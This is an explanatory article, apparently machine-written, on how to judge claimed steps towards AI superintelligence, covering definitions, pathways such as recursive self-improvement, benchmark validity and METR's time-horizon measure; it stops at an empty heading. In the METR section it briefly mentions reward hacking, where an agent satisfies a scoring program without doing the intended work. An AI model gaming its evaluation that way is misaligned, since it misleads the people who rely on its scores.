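# Near-term precursors to artificial superintelligence

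## What would count as a step towards superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would outperform large groups of human experts in almost every domain. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could rewrite itself, with each version better at producing the next. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge compared the resulting break in human history to a singularity, the point in a black hole past which nothing can be known.

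Since 2025 the discussion has turned to existing products. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points to programs that write software largely on their own, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes this claim and doubts it. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more careful, denying that self-improving AI had arrived and describing the present stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

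A precursor is a development that people regard as an early step towards superintelligence. Whether it qualifies depends on what superintelligence is, which route leads to it, and what "precursor" means, and writers disagree on all three. *The Einstein Test* (2025) notes that the field has no specific milestones for the approach to superintelligence, so people may not recognise a system's potential until it is already superintelligent.

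### AGI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the most detailed recent definitions, separating artificial general intelligence (AGI) from artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Present models already exceed people in many ways, such as how much text they can take in, but fall short in others. The first AGI would therefore be far above the human median in some areas by the time it reached the median in its weakest ones.

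One definition of superintelligence sets a very high bar. The system must be general, which rules out programs that beat everyone in a single field, such as AlphaGo in the board game Go and AlphaFold in predicting the shapes of proteins. It must also reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a whole research specialism or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The system should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time.

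One clause limits the experts to the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever beat "humans". Genewein and colleagues also consider a different test, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to its performance. They set this test aside, partly because the bar could rise much higher as people use AI to amplify their own abilities.

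These definitions don't draw a sharp line. They are based on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages performance over every task a computer program could define, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score can't be calculated exactly, but it treats intelligence as a continuum. A system that matched experts in every area but did not surpass them would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

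Legislators have defined superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a US bill by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which would probably include an ordinary AGI. In Britain, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A system could meet ControlAI's definition while knowing little biology. How close an advance comes to superintelligence can therefore depend on the definition. A strict definition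 is more useful for judging precursors, because under a loose one almost any improvement can pass for the last step.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much better at thinking, in the way that people can do things other animals cannot do at any speed.

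*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. The forms suit different work. Someone searching the internet for a single fact at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives do well on tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, but their members have to spend time communicating. Corporations are the closest existing example, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

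Bostrom also argued that each form could eventually produce the others, for instance if a fast mind used its extra time to design a better one. The standard set by Genewein and colleagues favours none of these forms, because it compares results with those of an organisation. Either a million fast but unremarkable copies or a single brilliant system might meet it.

### Models, agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

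A model here means a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. They then train it further, including through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines how its parameters change. After training, the parameters are frozen, so conversations don't change them. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training has ended, would change this. A frozen model can still do better on a hard question if it has more test-time compute, which is computing power used while it answers, typically for long written reasoning.

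A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until the task is done. The software that runs the loop is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, executes the commands the model writes, and returns the results. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes more elaborate scaffolds with layers for memory, planning and acquiring skills. An agent can therefore improve because someone trained a better model or wrote a better scaffold, and the two kinds of improvement can look alike from outside.

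Errors accumulate when an agent works in a loop. Ding and Wang give the example of a purchasing agent that must find suppliers, compare them, ask about custom work, negotiate, pay, and verify delivery. If each of the six steps succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 0.8 per step, the chain succeeds about 26% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never retries, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better. The accumulation of errors still explains why the length of task an agent can finish attracts so much attention.

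A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problems from software projects, and a proposed repair is counted as correct if the project's tests then pass. The score measures how well a particular model in a particular scaffold does on those tasks. It does not by itself show how well they would do on other work.

### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and Ding and Wang find the same four across the wider literature.

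Scaling extends what has worked so far by using larger models, more data and more computing power. Its natural unit is effective compute, which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, then round down the product of 11.25. Scaling is the only pathway with enough history to fit a forecast. It might lead to superintelligence even if individual models stopped improving, since billions of human-level systems, each running at many times human speed, would be hard not to call superintelligent. The main uncertainty is whether ability will increase smoothly, in jumps or with diminishing returns as scale grows. Raw computing power has seldom been enough alone. Even in chess, brute-force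 search fails without good rules of thumb about which moves to examine.

A new kind of AI is the hardest pathway to discuss because it has not been invented yet. It might involve a different architecture, hardware modelled on neurons, or a system that learns by trial and error from the start instead of from human text. Genewein and colleagues contrast these paradigm shifts with evolutions of the present approach, such as tool use, longer memory and continual learning. They expect that even AGI will need some of those evolutions. This pathway is uncertain because it is hard to predict both the new approach and the obstacles it would bring.

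Collectives of agents would reach superintelligence by working together on problems that no single agent could solve, much as a research institute handles problems too hard for any one scholar. The group might be a fully automated company with a central plan, or a market in which agents buy and sell services without anyone designing the whole. Copies of a single model can exchange far more information than human staff can, so an organisation made up of them might need few layers of management. But human groups also benefit from the variety of their members, and it is an open question whether near-identical copies can do the same. The main uncertainty about this pathway is how abilities emerge in large systems of interacting parts, which scientists understand poorly.

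Recursive self-improvement, the modern form of Good's idea, is a loop in which AI systems help to improve AI and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI can write better code and designs for its successors. It can also produce data for them to learn from, such as proofs, tools and worked solutions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself while its design stayed fixed. Finally, groups of agents can specialise and put the effort they save into further improvements. Weak versions of the loop, with people still involved, are arguably running now. There is no precedent for forecasting a strong version. Growth might accelerate without any obvious limit, taper off quickly, or fall somewhere in between.

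Progress can occur on all four pathways at once, and an advance on one may speed up the others. For example, more computing power allows more agents to run, those agents can do more research, and that research may produce a new kind of AI. Each pathway also has obstacles, such as shortages of data and the time experiments take, any of which might slow or stop progress.

### Component, cause or sign

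People who call something a precursor may be making any of three claims about it.

A step towards superintelligence may be a component that a superintelligence would contain. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) uses "precursory capabilities" in this sense, to mean the smaller skills without which a more advanced one is impossible. The paper is about warning signs in companies' safety policies, but the same reasoning applies more generally. Tool use is a current example. A system that outdoes an entire research field would presumably have to run simulations and query databases, and models already use outside programs to do both. A necessary component can still be the easy part to build, so having it is little evidence of how much work remains.

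A precursor is a cause if it speeds up the arrival of superintelligence, whether or not any part of it ends up in the finished system. Coding agents inside AI companies are the obvious example today. If they reduce the time that research programming takes, better models will come sooner, even if those models then make the agents obsolete.

A sign correlates with progress but does not contribute to it. AI proofs of open mathematical problems are the best example, such as the one on the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention. A theorem about fluids does not help build the next model, but the ability to find it may reflect reasoning skills that are useful elsewhere. AI researchers also rely on signs. In 22 transcripts of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants discuss what evidence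 would considerably change their views. They mention coding ability most often, eight times. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code, all correct. A sign can stop correlating with progress, for instance when developers train a model specifically to do what observers are watching for.

ControlAI's bill makes similar distinctions for legal purposes. It would regulate precursor "resources", starting with computing power; "skills" that indicate proximity to superintelligence, including cyberattack and the manipulation of people; and "accelerants", starting with automated AI research. Resources and accelerants are causes, and skills are signs by the bill's own wording. But the classification depends on how superintelligence is defined. ControlAI defines it as the power to overcome a state's authorities, so skill at cyberattack looks like a component too.

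A single development can also play several parts. Coding agents are a cause where laboratories use them for research and a sign where outsiders follow their scores. Eight developments dominate the debate, and their supporters make roughly these claims for them:

| Development | Pathway | Kind of precursor | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A new kind of AI | Component | A superintelligence would pass exact calculation, search and simulation to other programs |
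| Coding agents | Recursive self-improvement | Cause, also a sign | Faster programming means faster AI research |
| Automated research | Recursive self-improvement | Cause | AI systems that choose and run experiments add to the supply of researchers |
| Self-modifying programs | Recursive self-improvement | Component | A program that rewrites itself is a small working model of the full loop |
| Agent teams | Collectives of agents | Component | Division of labour among agents is how a collective would think |
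| AI mathematics | No single one; most often scaling | Sign | Hard proofs indicate a growing general power to reason |
| Larger compute | Scaling | Cause | More computing power yields abler models and more copies of them |
| Continual learning | A new kind of AI | Component | A system that matches a research field must keep what it learns |

Some of these placements are debatable. A mathematical discovery is a cause when it is a better algorithm for computers, such as the faster methods of matrix multiplication that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found, because training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. Self-modifying programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Ding and Wang list under recursive self-improvement, would also be a cause if their changes carried over to the leading models.

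The evidence needed also depends on the kind of claim. Evidence that something is a component of superintelligence must show that superintelligence is impossible without it. Evidence that it is a cause must show that it speeds up AI research. Evidence that it is a sign must show that it has tracked general ability in the past and still does. Even then, something that only resembles a step can be mistaken for one, unless tests can show, for example, that the gain holds up in a fair comparison and leads to further gains.

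## How can a real step be told from a resemblance?

A program can do something impressive without bringing anyone closer to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called overlooking this the "first-step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit the fallacy assume that AI research has been moving along a single line towards human-like intelligence since its earliest programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon, even though more climbing would never get it there.

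The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). One fallacy she lists is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and her examples are three systems that people greeted as first steps: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Dreyfus thought the obstacle people kept failing to foresee was common sense, and the expert systems of the 1980s ran into it. Specialists wrote down rules for a field such as medicine, but the programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on background knowledge they had never thought to write down.

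But Mitchell's history also includes a first step that later systems built on. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious. Eleven years later Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. Even so, Mitchell calls the perceptron a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks. Getting from one to the other took about fifty years and required many more layers, huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. GPT-3 has also been a better first step than the other two systems on her list, because developers of today's leading models still begin as OpenAI did, by training a large network to predict text.

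Dreyfus's argument shows that early success is weak evidence that an approach is right, but it doesn't show that the approach is wrong. Critics can also be mistaken about obstacles. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do.

In a 2026 forum thread, *Sparks of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), one participant offers an alternative to the monkey comparison, likening today's agents to sparks in a dry forest. The first spark is the hardest to get, and each later stage, from ember to campfire to wildfire, comes more easily than the last. Another participant replies, "Not all sparks are sparks of wildfires", and suggests that the automation of routine AI research is the one that might catch. Neither participant proves the case, and the first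 says so. But the two comparisons differ in a way that researchers can check. A fire produces the heat it needs to spread, whereas climbing a tree doesn't help a monkey get past the top.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Like other chess programs of its time, it searched through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It then scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up points for features such as king safety and pawn structure. The machine had 480 purpose-built chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*).

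Most of the work behind Deep Blue's victory was specific to chess. Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough already and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000 between Kasparov's win in 1996 and the rematch. They added some of the new features to fix particular weaknesses in the earlier games. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Campbell says that if the rules of chess changed even a little, the team would have to start over.

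According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, others applied the chess computer's architecture to financial modelling, and computers it inspired helped with data mining and drug development. These uses drew on the experience of making many processors work on one problem at once. That may count as a contribution to scaling, but the chess program itself had no part in it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016, learned from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero did without the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and a neural network with random parameters, θ. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move, the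 program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. This search produces its own move probabilities, **π**, which have the benefit of looking ahead. When the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training changes θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and −**π**ᵀ log **p** is large when its immediate guesses differ from what the search found. The last term, weighted by a constant c, discourages very large parameters. The updated network then guides the next games, so the search starts from better guesses.

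AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and later lost none of 100 games to it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that generality and strength could go together. The same learning method worked for all three games, but the researchers had to train a separate copy for each, so the finished chess player had learned nothing about Go.

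DeepMind later used that way of learning outside games. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), its co-founder Demis Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove formal mathematical statements, and together with AlphaGeometry 2 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis also traces AlphaEvolve and Gemini's Deep Think mode back to AlphaGo. This is a company's account of its own work, and the link to Deep Think is looser, since its approach was only "inspired by AlphaGo". The clearest reuse was in formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof as surely as it can tell who won a game of chess, so the program gets a reliable score for every attempt.

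Deep Blue's strength came largely from chess knowledge that people had put into it, while AlphaZero's came from a procedure for acquiring knowledge. The difference was visible at the time, because Deep Blue's builders reported how much they had tuned by hand and AlphaZero's reported results in three games. The perceptron is a harder case because it would have failed almost any sensible test in 1969, when the data, chips and training methods it needed did not yet exist. A failed test is therefore evidence only about a development in its present form, since a missing part may still turn up decades later.

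### Mapping what depends on what

Another approach is to work out in advance which developments would matter most. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose doing this with experts from many fields, including machine learning, psychology and animal cognition. The experts list milestones on the way to some event, then draw a causal map in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks, which lie on the only path to something important. These milestones are the "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

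Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as matching an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They started from interviews in which 25 experts said what machine learning still lacked. Part of the resulting map runs as follows:

| Milestone | What it would help to unlock |
|---|---|
| Variable binding (representing a role, such as "buyer", separately from whoever fills it) | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
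| Flexible memory (storing, recognising and reusing knowledge) | Learning from changing data, continual learning, revising old interpretations |
| Grammar | Nothing in this part of the map |

On this map, variable binding has four outgoing arrows, flexible memory has three and grammar has none. Someone using the map would treat a program with flexible memory as a warning, because continual learning might soon follow, but would not be alarmed by a program with better grammar.

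Events since 2021 show how hard such a map is to check. Models now write grammatical text and reach gold-medal standard in mathematics, yet Toner, Beers and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that models still have no way to accumulate skills over time as people do. The evidence fits two explanations. Models may have acquired variable binding but need something else as well for flexible memory, or they may have reached grammar by a route that is missing from the map.

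Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves as an illustration and expected experts to revise them. They also warn that uncertainty grows as the event becomes more abstract, which would make a map of the path to superintelligence even less certain. They would rather watch some false canaries than miss a real one. They acknowledge that a good map might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on. The method also depends on some time passing between a milestone and its consequences, and there may be very little.

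### Why a benchmark score can rise without the ability

People usually judge whether AI has reached a milestone by its benchmark scores. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. One example in the paper is GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. It gives models short school mathematics word problems and scores them by the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. A model's score can go up for several reasons besides better reasoning.

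Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close variants of them, get into the training data. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems by reasoning but has also memorised a fifth of the benchmark's answers. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, but only 50% on new problems of the same kind. Something like this has probably happened with GSM8K, since researchers saw scores drop significantly when they tested models on a new set of similar questions. Bean and colleagues say contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

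Developers can tune to a test even if it hasn't leaked. They try many methods and keep those that raise the score on a popular benchmark. After enough rounds, the methods they have kept suit that benchmark especially well, including its peculiarities.

A narrow choice of tasks can mislead too. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions were readily available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

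Some gains are due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 60% on a benchmark of 100 independent tasks will score between about 50 and 70 in 95% of runs. A rise of five points between two models could therefore be chance, yet only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Names can make it harder to tell a real step from a resemblance. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers for calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Mitchell applies the same criticism to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". Models beat people on several of these benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and headlines announced that computers could read better than humans.

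The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves, and when two reviewers coded the same paper they agreed only moderately well. Benchmark scores can still be useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, even with contamination. The problem is that people also treat it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

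### Five tests

There is no standard checklist for precursors. The history above and recent research on self-improvement suggest five tests for any development that people call a step towards superintelligence.

**Constraint.** One test is whether the development loosens a limit that holds back a pathway to superintelligence. If programming takes up half the time of an AI project, making it instantaneous will at most double the project's speed, because the other half remains. People often disagree about what the limits are. Toner and colleagues, reporting on an expert workshop in July 2025, give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see a lack of general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may see poor software that developers will soon fix. The workshop found that both camps could explain away contrary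 evidence this way. It helps to name the limit in advance, along with the result that would show it has gone. Forecasters do something similar, with a mixed record.

One test of a real step is whether the gain transfers to unseen, loosely specified tasks. Toner and colleagues call such tasks "messy", meaning that they have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve people or changing systems, or have no easy measure of success. Few evaluations include them, because clean tasks are easier to write and score. A gain that appears only on clean tasks may still be useful, but a superintelligence would have to run whole research programmes, which are very messy.

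**Fair comparison.** A real step should beat a simpler system that has equal computing power and human help. For example, a team of ten agents should compete with one agent that may use as much computing power as the whole team. Human help includes hints, corrections and picking the best answer from many. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about self-improvement in robots, formalizes this comparison. Let P be a procedure for training a learner, L₀ the learner before training, and J a score. A new procedure P′ is better than P only if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)), with the same starting learner, resources and evaluation. Otherwise, the new procedure might win just because it had a better starting learner, more resources or an easier evaluation.

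**Retention** means that a gain lasts and passes to the next system. An agent may find a clever way around a problem but lose it when the session ends. Retention requires something that survives, such as changed parameters, a tool or notes. In the same notation, an artifact A from earlier work has lasting use if J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)), meaning that a fresh learner does better with A than without it.

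One test is **compounding**, or whether a gain makes the next gain easier. It matters most for self-modifying programs, from EURISKO in the early 1980s to the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026) stresses that repeated improvement is not enough. A system that updates its memory a thousand times under a fixed rule gets better without getting better at improving. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement happens.

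Compounding is hard to see in a graph of scores. If every round of improvement adds two points, there may be no compounding, or the system may be getting better at making improvements while the problem gets harder. To tell which, an experiment can run the next round twice from the same starting point, once with the original improver and once with the improved one. If the improved version produces a larger gain with the same resources, the earlier change has helped. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a further control that keeps the improver but withholds the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, to measure how much of the benefit comes from that knowledge.

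Here is how the two game-playing programs do on the five tests:

| Test | Deep Blue's chess program (1997) | AlphaZero (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No pathway depended on better chess | Removed the need for human examples where a computer can score the result |
| Transfer | None, since even a small change of rules meant a new system | Three board games, with separate training for each, but no messy tasks |
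| Fair comparison | Beat a person, which says little about simpler programs with equal hardware | Beat the best specialised programs, but on different hardware and after training with thousands of chips |
| Retention | IBM reused the experience of parallel computing, not the chess knowledge | DeepMind reused the learning and search methods in AlphaProof |
| Compounding | None, since people made each improvement | Partial, since better play gave better games to learn from, but the learning rule stayed fixed |

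AlphaZero does much better on the five tests than Deep Blue but does not pass them all. How much that matters depends on the claim being made. A development must pass all five to support a claim that it is the start of recursive self-improvement, because that pathway consists of gains that last and lead to further gains. This applies to self-modifying programs, and to automated research whenever people say that it will be self-reinforcing.

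Most other claims need to pass only the tests of constraint, transfer and fair comparison. Tool use can be a component of superintelligence even if having one tool doesn't make the next easier to build. A team of agents that beats a single agent with equal computing power is evidence for the collective pathway even if the team retains nothing afterwards. Claims of continual learning must also pass the retention test, because the term means retaining what was learned. The constraint test differs slightly for a sign, such as an AI proof of a famous conjecture. The proof doesn't loosen a limit itself, so the test is whether finding it required an ability that earlier systems lacked and that a pathway needs.

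Both standards apply to coding agents. A claim that they make AI research 20% faster requires evidence that the work they speed up was limiting the pace of research, that the gain extends to real projects, and that researchers with ordinary tools and the same resources would have been slower. A claim that they have started an intelligence explosion also requires evidence that the gains carry over into the next generation of models, and that those models bring the following generation sooner than it would otherwise have come.

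## Do tool use and longer tasks show growing general ability?

Early chatbots gave an answer and stopped. By late 2026, models also run programs, search the web and work on a problem for hours. Many people take this as evidence of growing general ability, but it supports that claim only if the new skills ease an important limit on what models can do, carry over to messy tasks and hold up in a fair comparison.

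### An agent at work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a good example of the agent loop. A routine upgrade at the company had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster.

The model begins with a text that contains the goal and a list of tools. It acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives its input, such as a command to list the failed jobs. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next call.

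Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced them reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

Tools make up for particular weaknesses in a model. A model may get a long multiplication wrong when it predicts the digits, but it can write a short program that gets it right. A search engine supplies facts from after the model's training, and files hold notes that would otherwise disappear at the end of a session. Running code is especially useful on long tasks because the result comes from outside the model. A crash can reveal an error that the model might keep missing if it only reread its own reasoning.

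None of this changes the model's frozen parameters, and the model still has to work out what a tool's output means. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a model failing to do so at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

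Tool use therefore passes the constraint test for calculation, access to information and checking, all of which a system doing research would need. It helps much less with poor judgement.

### How METR measures time horizon

Much of the case for growing ability comes from one graph by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version.

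METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work.

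Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability P of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, a 50% chance for a 12-hour task and a 20% chance for a 48-hour task.

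A 12-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon is expected to succeed at about half of 12-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. An agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, and someone familiar with it might finish much sooner.

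### From seconds to hours

Jack Clark and Anthropic both trace the growth in METR's figures. In *Import AI 455*, Clark starts with GPT-3.5, which could do tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds | Clark |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | About 4 minutes | Anthropic |
| o1 | 2024 | About 40 minutes | Clark |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | About 1.5 hours | Anthropic |
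| GPT-5.2 (High) | 2025 | About 6 hours | Clark |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Anthropic |

The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, already put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At one doubling every four months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 12 × 2³ = 96 hours in a year, more than two working weeks. At the older seven-month pace, it would reach about 39 hours.

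Much of this growth may come from making fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent has to complete a series of steps and can't recover from a failure. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it has an even chance of lasting between six and seven steps. With a 99% chance, it has an even chance of lasting about 69. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes tasks roughly ten times as long feasible, even if the agent is no better at any step it already gets right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. A longer horizon is therefore weak evidence of new kinds of thinking. But unreliability did limit long work, so reducing it counts under the constraint test.

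METR's older task set can no longer measure the best models well. Few tasks remain that these models fail, and METR needs plenty of them to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the set has few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for these are guesses more often than for shorter tasks. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

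The new tasks in METR's November 2026 update include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) found a similar contrast when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (those with a checkable result), but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

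### How far to trust the trend

Statisticians have questioned whether each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30, then rose more steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise in AI time horizons from four minutes in 2024 to an hour and a half in 2025 fell within this flatter range, but the later rise to 12 hours did not.

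The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual variation between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time is thus better established than any particular horizon, though it could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

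### Work without a tidy score

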